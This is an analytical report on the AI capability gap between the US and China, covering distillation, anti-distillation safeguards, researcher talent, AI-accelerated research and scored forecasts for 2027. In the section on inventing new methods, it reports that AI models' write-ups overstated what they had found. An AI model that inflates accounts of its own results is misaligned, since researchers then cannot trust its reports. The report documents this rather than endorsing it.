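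Developers can also reproduce an advance quickly without training on another model's outputs, because it can be enough to know that the advance is possible and roughly how it works. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several labs had their own within months. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic, which did not need large-scale distillation, built one in about two weeks. In biology, a small academic team came fairly close to matching DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information about how it worked.

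Published Chinese work, such as DeepSeek's weights and papers, has also helped Chinese companies catch up. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that many of them had needed only six months to get near the best open models, and that some had begun only after DeepSeek's success. SemiAnalysis finds that in each new era of AI, open models take about half as long to catch up as they did in the previous one, and it treats distillation as one of several ways in which secrets leak. Chinese companies still do their own research as well. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs.

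American companies borrow from China too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. Price is a major reason. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an executive at the browser maker Mozilla said that cheaper models could handle many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the cost. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes a circle in which the West creates the frontier, Chinese models pass on part of its capability, and Western companies then depend on those Chinese models. Using a model that its developer gives away is different from extracting one against its owner's terms, but American developers do also benefit from Chinese efficiency.

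Some claims about Chinese models rest on an analysis of which words and phrases each model overuses. This analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on Gemini's, but it also suggests that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's output. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight the analysis deserves, and a model could also come to overuse the same words and phrases by training on AI-written text from the web.

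### The safeguards of 2026

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards that made their models harder to distil. If Chinese progress depends heavily on those models' output, it should now slow, and there are signs that it has. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One of Reuters' two sources on the delay partly blamed the safeguards, according to The Business Times. A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had also slowed its work.

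GLM-5.5's delay has other possible causes. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model on which Z.ai built GLM-5.4. If Z.ai uses the same amount of data and activates the same share of the parameters, training takes four times as much computing power. Training was still unfinished in late November, and Z.ai hoped to complete it by the end of the year. Z.ai was also starting up a data centre with Chinese chips, which may need new software. The new rule on foreign data centres came too late to explain much of the delay. Developers also often miss deadlines without outside interference.

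On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which Constantin calls a stopgap. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, the company made up for much of the model's smaller size through its own engineering, while output from American models was becoming harder to get. It would also have less reason to hurry GLM-5.5.

All the leading Chinese labs faced the safeguards at about the same time, so the effect is hard to isolate by comparing labs that lost access with similar ones that didn't. Several released strong models anyway. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came out in October with a shorter lag than K3, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November. But these labs may have trained on answers collected before the safeguards improved, in which case the effect would appear only in their next models.

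Labs can also switch to distilling other companies' models. Reuters reported on 26 November that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead, whose latest releases were attractive substitutes. Safeguards at two companies may therefore only shift distillation to others. The substitute might be worse, though. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was slightly behind K3.1 Pro, the Moonshot model it would be used to improve, on the Artificial Analysis index. Distilling Gemini could still improve Moonshot's models at particular skills where Gemini is better.

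### Homegrown and US-derived capability

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current gap in months matters less than what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own computing power, researchers and data, and a US-derived part. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, practice tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, and the use of American models in AI development. They focus most on distillation because its effect is plausibly large and American companies could do something about it.

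A small change to the earlier model of a steady lag shows why the division matters. Suppose that a follower makes progress at a homegrown speed h and learns from the leader at a speed proportional to the gap G, so that its total speed is h + kG. While the lag is steady, this equals the leader's speed v. Let s = h / v be the homegrown share of the follower's progress and L its backward-looking gap. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after

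L × ln(1/s) / (1 − s) months

If the leader stops and also cuts off everything that the follower learns from it, only the homegrown speed remains, and catching up takes

L / s months

For a lag of five months, this gives:

| Homegrown share | Leader stops, access continues | Leader stops and cuts off access |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.6 months | 6.3 months |
| 50% | 6.9 months | 10 months |
| 20% | 10.1 months | 25 months |

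The backward-looking gap is five months in every row, but the time a leader could stop without losing its lead ranges from under six months to more than two years. Preventing distillation would add a few weeks if the homegrown share is high, but if the share is low, it would add more time than most of the differences between published estimates of the lag.

In the model, if American labs slow down but stay faster than the Chinese homegrown speed, their lead shrinks to a new level without disappearing. With a homegrown share of 50%, a 25% slowdown would halve the gap in points and cut the lag from five months to just over three. At the same share, a slowdown of more than 50% would let Chinese labs overtake them.

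For this purpose, though, some of the US-derived part should count as homegrown. A smuggled or rented Nvidia chip keeps working when American labs pause, as does an American coding assistant that a Chinese lab uses for its research. But distillation yields less as the student model approaches a teacher model that has stopped improving. A lab that relied on American chips but did its own research could therefore keep advancing through a pause, while one that relied mainly on the outputs of American models would slow down as it caught up.

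## Researchers, and AI that does research

China's homegrown progress depends on its researchers finding training methods that get more out of scarce chips. China produces more leading AI researchers than any other country, although most of the very best ones work in the United States. AI models have also begun to do some of the research, which could favour American labs because they have better models and far more chips to run them on.

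### Where researchers train and work

The best-known count is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute. MacroPolo sampled papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and looked up where the authors had studied and worked. It treated these authors as roughly the top fifth of the field and assigned each to the country of their first degree.

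| Share of the top fifth of researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

China's share of the jobs grew two and a half times in three years, while its share of first degrees grew by about 60%, which suggests that more Chinese researchers were staying at home or returning. However, among roughly the top 2% of authors in 2022, 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China.

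In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's five main papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often for just a year. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took the older route of training in the United States, earning a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2019 (O'Brien, 2026, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*).

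Established researchers have not gone back to China in large numbers. In late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 still did. Visa policy may affect younger people more. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use, and in October China opened a new visa for young scientists and engineers. Even a sharp change in where graduates go would take years to affect models, so it is very unlikely to determine the gap in 2027.

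Author counts are a rough guide to research strength. The 2022 data predate the boom that followed ChatGPT, when most of today's leading Chinese start-ups were founded. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little of their best work, so a count of papers misses many of their staff. An author list also counts an intern who cleaned data the same as the person who had the main idea. Still, the counts make it unlikely that Chinese labs are short of able people, and DeepSeek's list shows that a team trained mostly in China can build a strong model.

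### What Chinese labs hire for

Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Reshapes Graduate Job Market* (2026) reported that AI-related roles made up about 26% of the jobs that Chinese "new economy" companies advertised in January and February 2026, up from 2.3% a year earlier. A good deal of this elevenfold rise probably comes from relabelling existing roles as AI-related, and few of the jobs involve building frontier models. The start-ups that build those models are small. In April, Caixin (2026) put Moonshot's staff at about 300, MiniMax's at over 400 and Z.ai's at over 1,000.

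*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba, most of them as they stood on 23 June. The clearest difference from American labs was in the experience required. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI asked for 5.5 years on average, and the Chinese labs for 1.6. Part of the gap comes from counting Chinese postings with no stated minimum as zero. Among postings that gave a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years, so the real difference may be closer to two years than four.

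Wu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to government policy, which pushes universities and employers towards campus recruitment. Nearly 20% of the engineering openings at the Chinese labs were campus postings. ByteDance has a programme for students and recent graduates, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, says the company "hires on ability, not experience". This fits the Hoover data, since a lab that hires people straight from Chinese universities will have many who have never worked elsewhere. Hiring this way may also have a drawback, because people learn to manage very large training runs mainly by doing it, and a lab with few chips can give its staff less practice.

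DeepSeek and Moonshot hire almost entirely for language models and products built on them, while ByteDance and Alibaba also hire for robots and wearable devices. DeepSeek and Moonshot's narrower focus may help explain how a company of 300 people can stay close to much larger American ones. The job postings also suggest that Chinese labs still prefer Nvidia chips for training their largest models and use domestic chips mostly to run models for users.

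Chinese labs are spread across more cities than American ones. Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai together account for 93% of the Chinese labs' job postings that state a location, while San Francisco alone accounts for about 85% of the American labs' postings. People take ideas with them when they change jobs, which is easier within one city, so San Francisco may have some advantage.

None of this shows how good the new staff are. Epoch AI warned in an earlier study of Western labs that a job posting describes a role a company wants to fill, and that one listing may lead to ten hires or none.

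### How a lead could feed on itself

At frontier labs, AI agents now write much of the code for experiments, start the runs, look for faults and summarise the results. If this helps researchers find improvements sooner, the next model will arrive earlier and be more help in developing the one after it. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached this point, but that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

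A small example shows what such a cycle does to a gap. Suppose two developers have both been gaining 1.2 points a month on the ECI, about the American rate since late 2024, and one is six months ahead. When the leader reaches 160 points, its models start to speed up its research. From then on, with C for its score,

speed = 1.2 × (1 + h × (C − 160)) points a month

where h is the extra speed that each point brings. With h = 0.05, research is twice as fast at 180 points as it was at 160. After t months the leader's score is

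C = 160 + 20 × (e^(0.06t) − 1)

Six months later, the follower reaches 160. The table compares a follower that then gets the same help from its models with one that gets only half as much (h = 0.025), perhaps because it has fewer chips to run agents on.

| Months | Leader's score | Gap in points, same help | Gap in points, half the help | Backward-looking gap, half the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
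| 0 | 160.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 168.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 6.0 months |
| 12 | 181.1 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 6.5 months |
| 18 | 198.9 | 17.8 | 21.6 | 7.6 months |
| 24 | 224.4 | 25.5 | 35.8 | 9.2 months |

If both get the same help, the follower stays exactly six months behind, but the gap in points more than triples. If five points still correspond to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete, the leader's model goes from completing tasks nearly three times as long as the follower's can to tasks more than thirty times as long.

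The lag in months grows only for the follower with less help, and slowly at first. It is two weeks longer after one year, a difference no existing test could detect, and three months longer after two years.

### How much faster research has become

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on what its agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out on 18 November, estimated how often they complete tasks that researchers hand to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

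| Length of task for a human | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages cover kinds of work with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving code for serving models. Researchers also changed what they delegated over the period, so some of the improvement may come from choosing better tasks for the agents.

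OpenAI's researchers use agents far more than they did in the summer. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. *Research acceleration* (2026), the OpenAI report of 6 September that gave the August figure, also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months, and that agents did very little high-level planning. This may be changing. Staff told OpenAI that humans had supplied the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, its coding agent, had helped with important pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

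Anthropic reports a similar rise. By its index, which relies partly on Claude's ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

These figures all measure activity, but Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, tried to measure results. From August to October 2026, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

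The main statistical evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the benchmarks' difficulty is distributed, and that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

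METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The result still surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Greenblatt, who had estimated Kimi K3's lag in pre-training, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

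Doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capability grows through better methods and through more training compute. If each contributes one unit of growth a year and compute keeps its pace, methods must contribute three units to raise the total from two to four. Methods in turn come from researchers' work and from experiments that need chips. If the two are equally important, then

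speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

and tripling that speed with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten today, since the easiest improvements go first.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

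### Reasons to doubt a lasting acceleration

Released models show much less of a speed-up. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 166 on the ECI by 23 October 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the old rate of 14 points a year would have brought the frontier to about 167 by October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored higher than 166, so the public frontier was probably at or somewhat above the old trend, but progress was nowhere near twice as fast. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the public models in the assessment could, on their own, suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview, and that the case for continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models.

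Both findings can be right if Anthropic sped up more than its rivals, or if American labs hold more back than they used to. In the second case, the true gap with China has grown even though the public gap hasn't changed.

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived and long before agents could do much research. If the growth rate doubles again, the cause might be a new training method that happened to arrive at the same time as better agents.

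AI models' weakest research skill so far is inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested models on a research problem that humans had recently solved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper describing the technique and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated what they had found.

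That is only one problem, and both models are older than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic used in October. But it does suggest that agents mostly save researchers time on ideas that humans have already had. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. Savings like these can be large, but they run out once setup takes almost no time and researchers spend most of their time choosing the right experiment.

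Epoch AI's Denain told Lambert in September that the labs' published figures were not very strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is stronger evidence than anything available in September. A speed-up of between 1.4 and 2 times at Anthropic seems likely, but it is far less certain whether it will grow.

### AI-assisted research in Chinese labs

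Public evidence from China consists mostly of scattered examples. The best is Moonshot's report that an early version of Kimi K3 did kernel work for the company's own developers. Wu and colleagues found openings for work on coding or coding agents at five of the six Chinese companies, all except MiniMax. These jobs are partly about products, but a lab that builds a coding agent will presumably also use it. No figures comparable to OpenAI's or METR's show how much any of this speeds up Chinese research.

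Small staffs are unlikely to limit Chinese labs' use of AI for research, since small teams have the most to gain from extra help, but a shortage of chips might. If each of Moonshot's roughly 300 employees used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, that usage would cost about $720,000 a day at list prices. Moonshot would pay much less by running its own model, but the chips serving its researchers would then be unavailable for customers or training runs.

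How much AI helps a lab's research also depends on how good its agents are. OpenAI's agents went from completing 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks to 46% in seven months, so a lab whose best agent is seven months behind might get about half as many finished tasks from it. If agents keep improving this quickly, a Chinese lab with a typical lag would get much less help from its agents than a leading US lab, even if it adopted them just as eagerly.

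### Leaks, open weights and the limits of compute

When ideas leak, followers also benefit from a leader's faster research. If Anthropic's agents help find a better training method and Moonshot learns of it three months later, Moonshot benefits from those agents too. In the earlier model of a steady lag, faster progress by the leader would widen the gap in points, but the follower would remain the same number of months behind.

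Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the details might show other labs how to go faster. This supports the view that ideas are valuable to followers, but it also shows that a leading lab is trying to keep its ideas secret. If AI agents make more of the discoveries and fewer are published, Chinese labs will learn less from American ones than they did in the years when the lag was steady.

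Open-weight models spread some of the help between labs. Z.ai or DeepSeek can download Moonshot's best model and use it for their own research, so the weaker Chinese labs need not fall far behind the strongest one. American start-ups can use it too. Anysphere has acknowledged that it built one of the main products in its coding tool, Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Open-weight models are less help to China in keeping up with the United States, because the most capable models remain closed. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October was about as good at hacking as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

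The compute available for experiments may come to limit research for every developer. In September, OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" and expected it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. On 7 August, the company had restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, which shows that researchers had experiments waiting for them.

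In Cotra's formula, a shortage of chips limits how much AI agents can speed up research. If agents multiply a lab's labour by ten but its chips for experiments stay the same, the lab finds new methods about 3.2 times as fast (√10). If labour counts for less than experiments, with an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same agents make the lab only about 1.6 times as fast. This limit would weaken the feedback and reduce the leader's acceleration.

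It would not bring the follower any closer, though. A Chinese lab with the same labour and a tenth of the chips for experiments would find new methods at 32% of the leader's speed under the first assumption and 16% under the second. If compute limits everyone, China's disadvantage in chips matters more, and China has to make up the difference through leaks and imitation. METR found no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted much of that analysis as well.

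## Forecasts for 2027 and how they are doing

A forecast about the gap can be scored only if it includes a scale, a date and a predicted result, and most people who say that China is catching up or falling behind leave out at least one of these. Of the forecasts that can be scored, those that put Chinese models about six months behind have been the most accurate. People who said that the American lead was over, or that it would keep growing, were usually proved wrong within months.

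### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, until superhuman AI arrives at the end of 2027. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. By August DeepCent is only two months behind.

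DeepCent owes this gain to the theft, which gives it a complete copy of an American model at once. Distillation would teach it only some of the model's skills. After the theft, DeepCent advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips, and its lag is more likely to grow than shrink. Although the lag falls to two months, a third of its former length, DeepCent has not come closer in capability, because OpenBrain's AI agents multiply the speed of its algorithmic research by 10 in June and by 25 in August. Two months of that research equal between 20 and 50 months at the old speed.

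Some of the scenario's claims about China can already be scored:

| Subject | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of AI computing power, mid-2026 | About 12% | About 10% of the computing power added since 2022 |
| Lag of the leading Chinese lab, mid-2026 | About six months | Five to six months |
| Organisation of Chinese research, from mid-2026 | The government starts merging the labs' work | The labs still compete |

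The forecast of China's lag was good, but the reasoning behind it has held up less well. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, explains why China would trail by only three to six months through 2028 with a fifth of America's computing power. The group expected China to concentrate its chips in a single project with 10% of the world's AI computing power, while the leading American company would have 15 to 20%. China has not concentrated its chips in this way. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, even told investors in July that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by thezvi.

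The leading labs are therefore much less equal in computing power than the group assumed. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each end 2026 with five times as much computing power as ByteDance's research team and over 36 times as much as DeepSeek. Chinese labs have stayed about as far behind as the group predicted, but with far fewer chips than the group assumed they would have.

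The AI Futures Project has since revised the scenario's dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but it did not grade China's lag. If everything after April 2025 happened at that slower pace, the theft would move from February 2027 to February 2028, and the two-month lag from August 2027 to November 2028.

The group has since moved its forecasts earlier. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is still more than a year after the scenario's date of March 2027. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's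 forecasts slightly further.

Actual progress may have moved closer to the scenario's schedule in late 2026. The scenario had AI speeding up a leading company's software research 1.9-fold by the end of the year, which can be checked against METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's main estimate is that overall progress doubled in speed, which by Cotra's reasoning requires methods to improve three times as fast. The lower estimate is a 1.4-fold speedup, which requires them to improve only 1.8 times as fast. AI caused only part of the acceleration, so Anthropic is slightly behind the scenario's schedule on the lower estimate and ahead of it on the main one.

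The AI Futures Project expects the gap after 2027 to depend on how strictly the United States enforces its chip controls. With weak enforcement, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 that falls to near zero in 2030. With strict enforcement, it expects the United States to hold a strong lead until 2035 or later. It does not expect China to catch up by the end of 2027 in either case.

### Two trend lines, two answers

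A simpler way to forecast is to fit a line to each country's best past scores and extend both lines. If the American line is G points higher and rises u points a year, while the Chinese line rises c points a year, they meet after

G / (c − u) years

if c is greater than u. Otherwise they never meet.

scaling01 did this in July 2026 on two scales and got opposite answers. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lines crossed in late 2027, and Moonshot's own line passed Anthropic's as early as February. On the ECI, Chinese models never caught up.

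The result depends on a small difference between two slopes, neither of which anyone knows precisely. Kimi K3 was 5.2 ECI points below Claude Fable 5 in July. With that gap, the growth rates that scaling01 found for individual companies give very different dates:

| Chinese growth (points a year) | American growth (points a year) | Lines meet |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 (Moonshot's rate) | 14.3 (OpenAI's rate) | Never |
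| 16.2 (Z.ai's rate) | 14.3 (OpenAI's rate) | Spring 2029 |
| 16.2 (Z.ai's rate) | 18.1 (Anthropic's rate without Mythos Preview) | Never |

The best Chinese score would have to rise about 3.6 points a year faster than the best American score to match it by the end of 2027. If American models keep gaining 14 points a year, Chinese models would need to gain nearly 18.

The choice of curve also matters, particularly on a scale that stops at 100. Suppose the best American model scores 70 one year and 80 the next, while the best Chinese model goes from 60 to 72.

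| Year | American score | Chinese score | Gap in points | American odds divided by Chinese odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 80 | 72 | 8 | 1.56 |

Extending the scores in straight lines shrinks the gap by two points a year and gives parity four years later, when both models would have an impossible score of 120 out of 100. If the scores are converted to odds, the gap is constant, so extending the trend implies that it will never close.

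scaling01 avoided the worst of this problem by fitting S-shaped curves to the Artificial Analysis scores. Removing the compression near the top did not change the result, since Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak growth than the American labs. The remaining explanations are less technical. The index gave more than half its weight to agentic tasks and short programming problems, which developers can improve quickly through reinforcement learning. scaling01 also looked at the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, and admits that this may have biased the comparison or that the period may simply have been a lucky one for them. The ECI forecast seems more trustworthy for general capability, which is also scaling01's own view.

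Artificial Analysis then changed the index. Version 5, launched on 27 October, raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 45% to 60%, and gave four complex agentic tasks 55% of the total weight. Huxiu reports that on a test of independent research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 13%. Four days before the launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been three points behind the American leader. On the new version, the best Chinese model started 12 points behind. Almost all of the increase in the gap must come from the new tests, because the models had hardly changed.

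By 8 December the gap had grown to 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, MiniMax M4, at 47. No Chinese model was in the top ten. Huxiu contrasts this with a gap of four points in January, but the January figure comes from an older version of the index. The increase from 12 to 18 points is a fair comparison, but it covers a little over a month in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models, so the gap may be near the top of its usual cycle.

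The crossing forecast for late 2027 is now hard to score, because nobody can extend the old index's trend line to the new index. The forecast that Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027 looks unlikely to come true however it is scored. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has 47 points, so Moonshot would have to make up 18 points in under three months.

### Reaching Mythos Preview's level

scaling01 also predicted when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview. This is easier to score because the target is a fixed level of capability, estimated at 161 ECI points.

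| Trend line | Central date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese frontier models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |

The intervals don't account for uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score, which scaling01 puts between 158 and 166. At the Chinese pace of about one point a month, the central date would be about three months earlier if the score were 158 and about five months later if it were 166.

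The target also moves when Epoch AI recalculates its index. Kimi K3 ended up at 157.3, above the preliminary 155.5 that scaling01 used, which by itself would bring the date closer. But Fable 5 also rose in the same period, from 160 to 162.5. If Mythos Preview's level rose by the same amount, the target is now 163.5. At its usual pace, Moonshot would reach that level in late December 2026, almost exactly when scaling01 predicted.

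In the ECI scores of 1 September, no Chinese model had reached 161 or 163.5. Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax have all released stronger models since then, and other tests suggest that at least one of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is close. The UK AI Security Institute found it comparable in hacking to Claude Mythos 5, which is a later model than Mythos Preview and presumably no weaker. On the Artificial Analysis index of 23 October, it scored two points above Claude Fable 5.1. A Chinese model has therefore probably matched Mythos Preview in hacking and in the everyday tasks that Artificial Analysis emphasised at the time, but this is unconfirmed for general capability as measured by the ECI.

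That would make Rob Lee's July forecast of a Chinese model "on par with Mythos" by the end of 2026 correct, since Lee, a cybersecurity specialist, was presumably thinking mainly of hacking. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a gap slightly shorter than the shortest forward-looking one in scaling01's intervals.

### Announcements of parity and of a growing lead

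Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) counted ten occasions for a new "DeepSeek moment" between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, about eight weeks apart on average. One was the launch of GPT-5, an American model whose reception made people doubt the US lead. Mowshowitz also half expected to repeat the discussion a week after K3, for a new Qwen model. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max about two weeks after K3, and a Bloomberg article compared it with the leading American model.

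Tests sometimes contradicted claims of parity within weeks. On 1 July 2026, UnHerd (2026) discussed a Wall Street Journal report that a new Z.ai model could rival Mythos at cybersecurity tasks such as finding bugs, and warned that one benchmark did not amount to a lead. Later government tests supported the warning, since GLM-5.2 got less than half as far as the leading American models in the simulated network attack.

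Headlines about K3 went further than the evidence. The Washington Examiner's opinion article of 27 July was headlined *China blows past America on AI* (2026), but its text said that China was "closing the gap quickly". DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put China "just a few months" behind, which was closer to the test results. But it exaggerated how fast China had caught up by saying that China once trailed by up to five years, more than four times the longest lag on the ECI.

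The table compares some prominent announcements with what happened over the following months. The lags are behind the American trend line on the ECI.

| Date | Announcement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 ends the American lead | Six months later the best Chinese model was 2.7 ECI points behind, and GPT-5 soon widened the gap to 5.2 |
| Mid-2025 | China has "a path" to surpass the United States | The lag grew from 6.0 months in September to 7.3 in January |
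| April 2026 | Stanford HAI: the gap has "effectively closed" | The lag fell from 7.6 months in April to 5.1 in July |
| April 2026 | McGuire: the American lead "may also be widening" | The same fall |
| July 2026 | Axios and Fedasiuk: China has caught up | By 8 December no Chinese model was in the Artificial Analysis top ten |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence: the gap is a record low of 3% | The gap on the Artificial Analysis index grew from 12 to 18 points by 8 December |

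The mid-2025 claim comes from *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI. The claim described a possibility and gave no date, so events over the next six months could not refute it. Of the two claims from April 2026, one was that the gap had closed and the other was that it might be growing. Over the next three months, the gap shrank but did not close.

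The last two rows cover less than six months, and they check claims based on some tests against results from different tests. The list also covers only well-known claims, which tend to be bold. Less dramatic estimates have done better. From September 2025 to July 2026, every new Chinese record on the ECI was between 5.1 and 8.3 months behind the American trend line, so a forecast of about half a year, perhaps a little more, would have been right throughout.

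Two forecasts of a growing gap are still open. In July McGuire expected the American advantage to grow within a year, so that forecast runs until July 2027. The December Artificial Analysis scores support it, but only weakly, because they come from a single index and followed a round of American releases. In November Ahmed raised the possibility of a nine-month lag but did not say when it might occur. Measured against the American trend line, that would be the longest lag since before September 2025.

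### Probabilities for 2027

The 2025 State of AI report, an annual review of the field, made one of the clearest predictions: "A Chinese lab overtakes the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard." It was due for grading in October 2026. The result has to cover broad capability and survive routine updates, so K3's first place in front-end coding does not count. Neither K3 nor K3.1 Pro reached first place on the Artificial Analysis index, so the prediction appears to have failed. Another prediction on the same page, that an open alternative to OpenAI's o1 would beat it on a range of reasoning benchmarks, did better. DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 on three published tests, but only by between 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points, which does not show that DeepSeek led overall.

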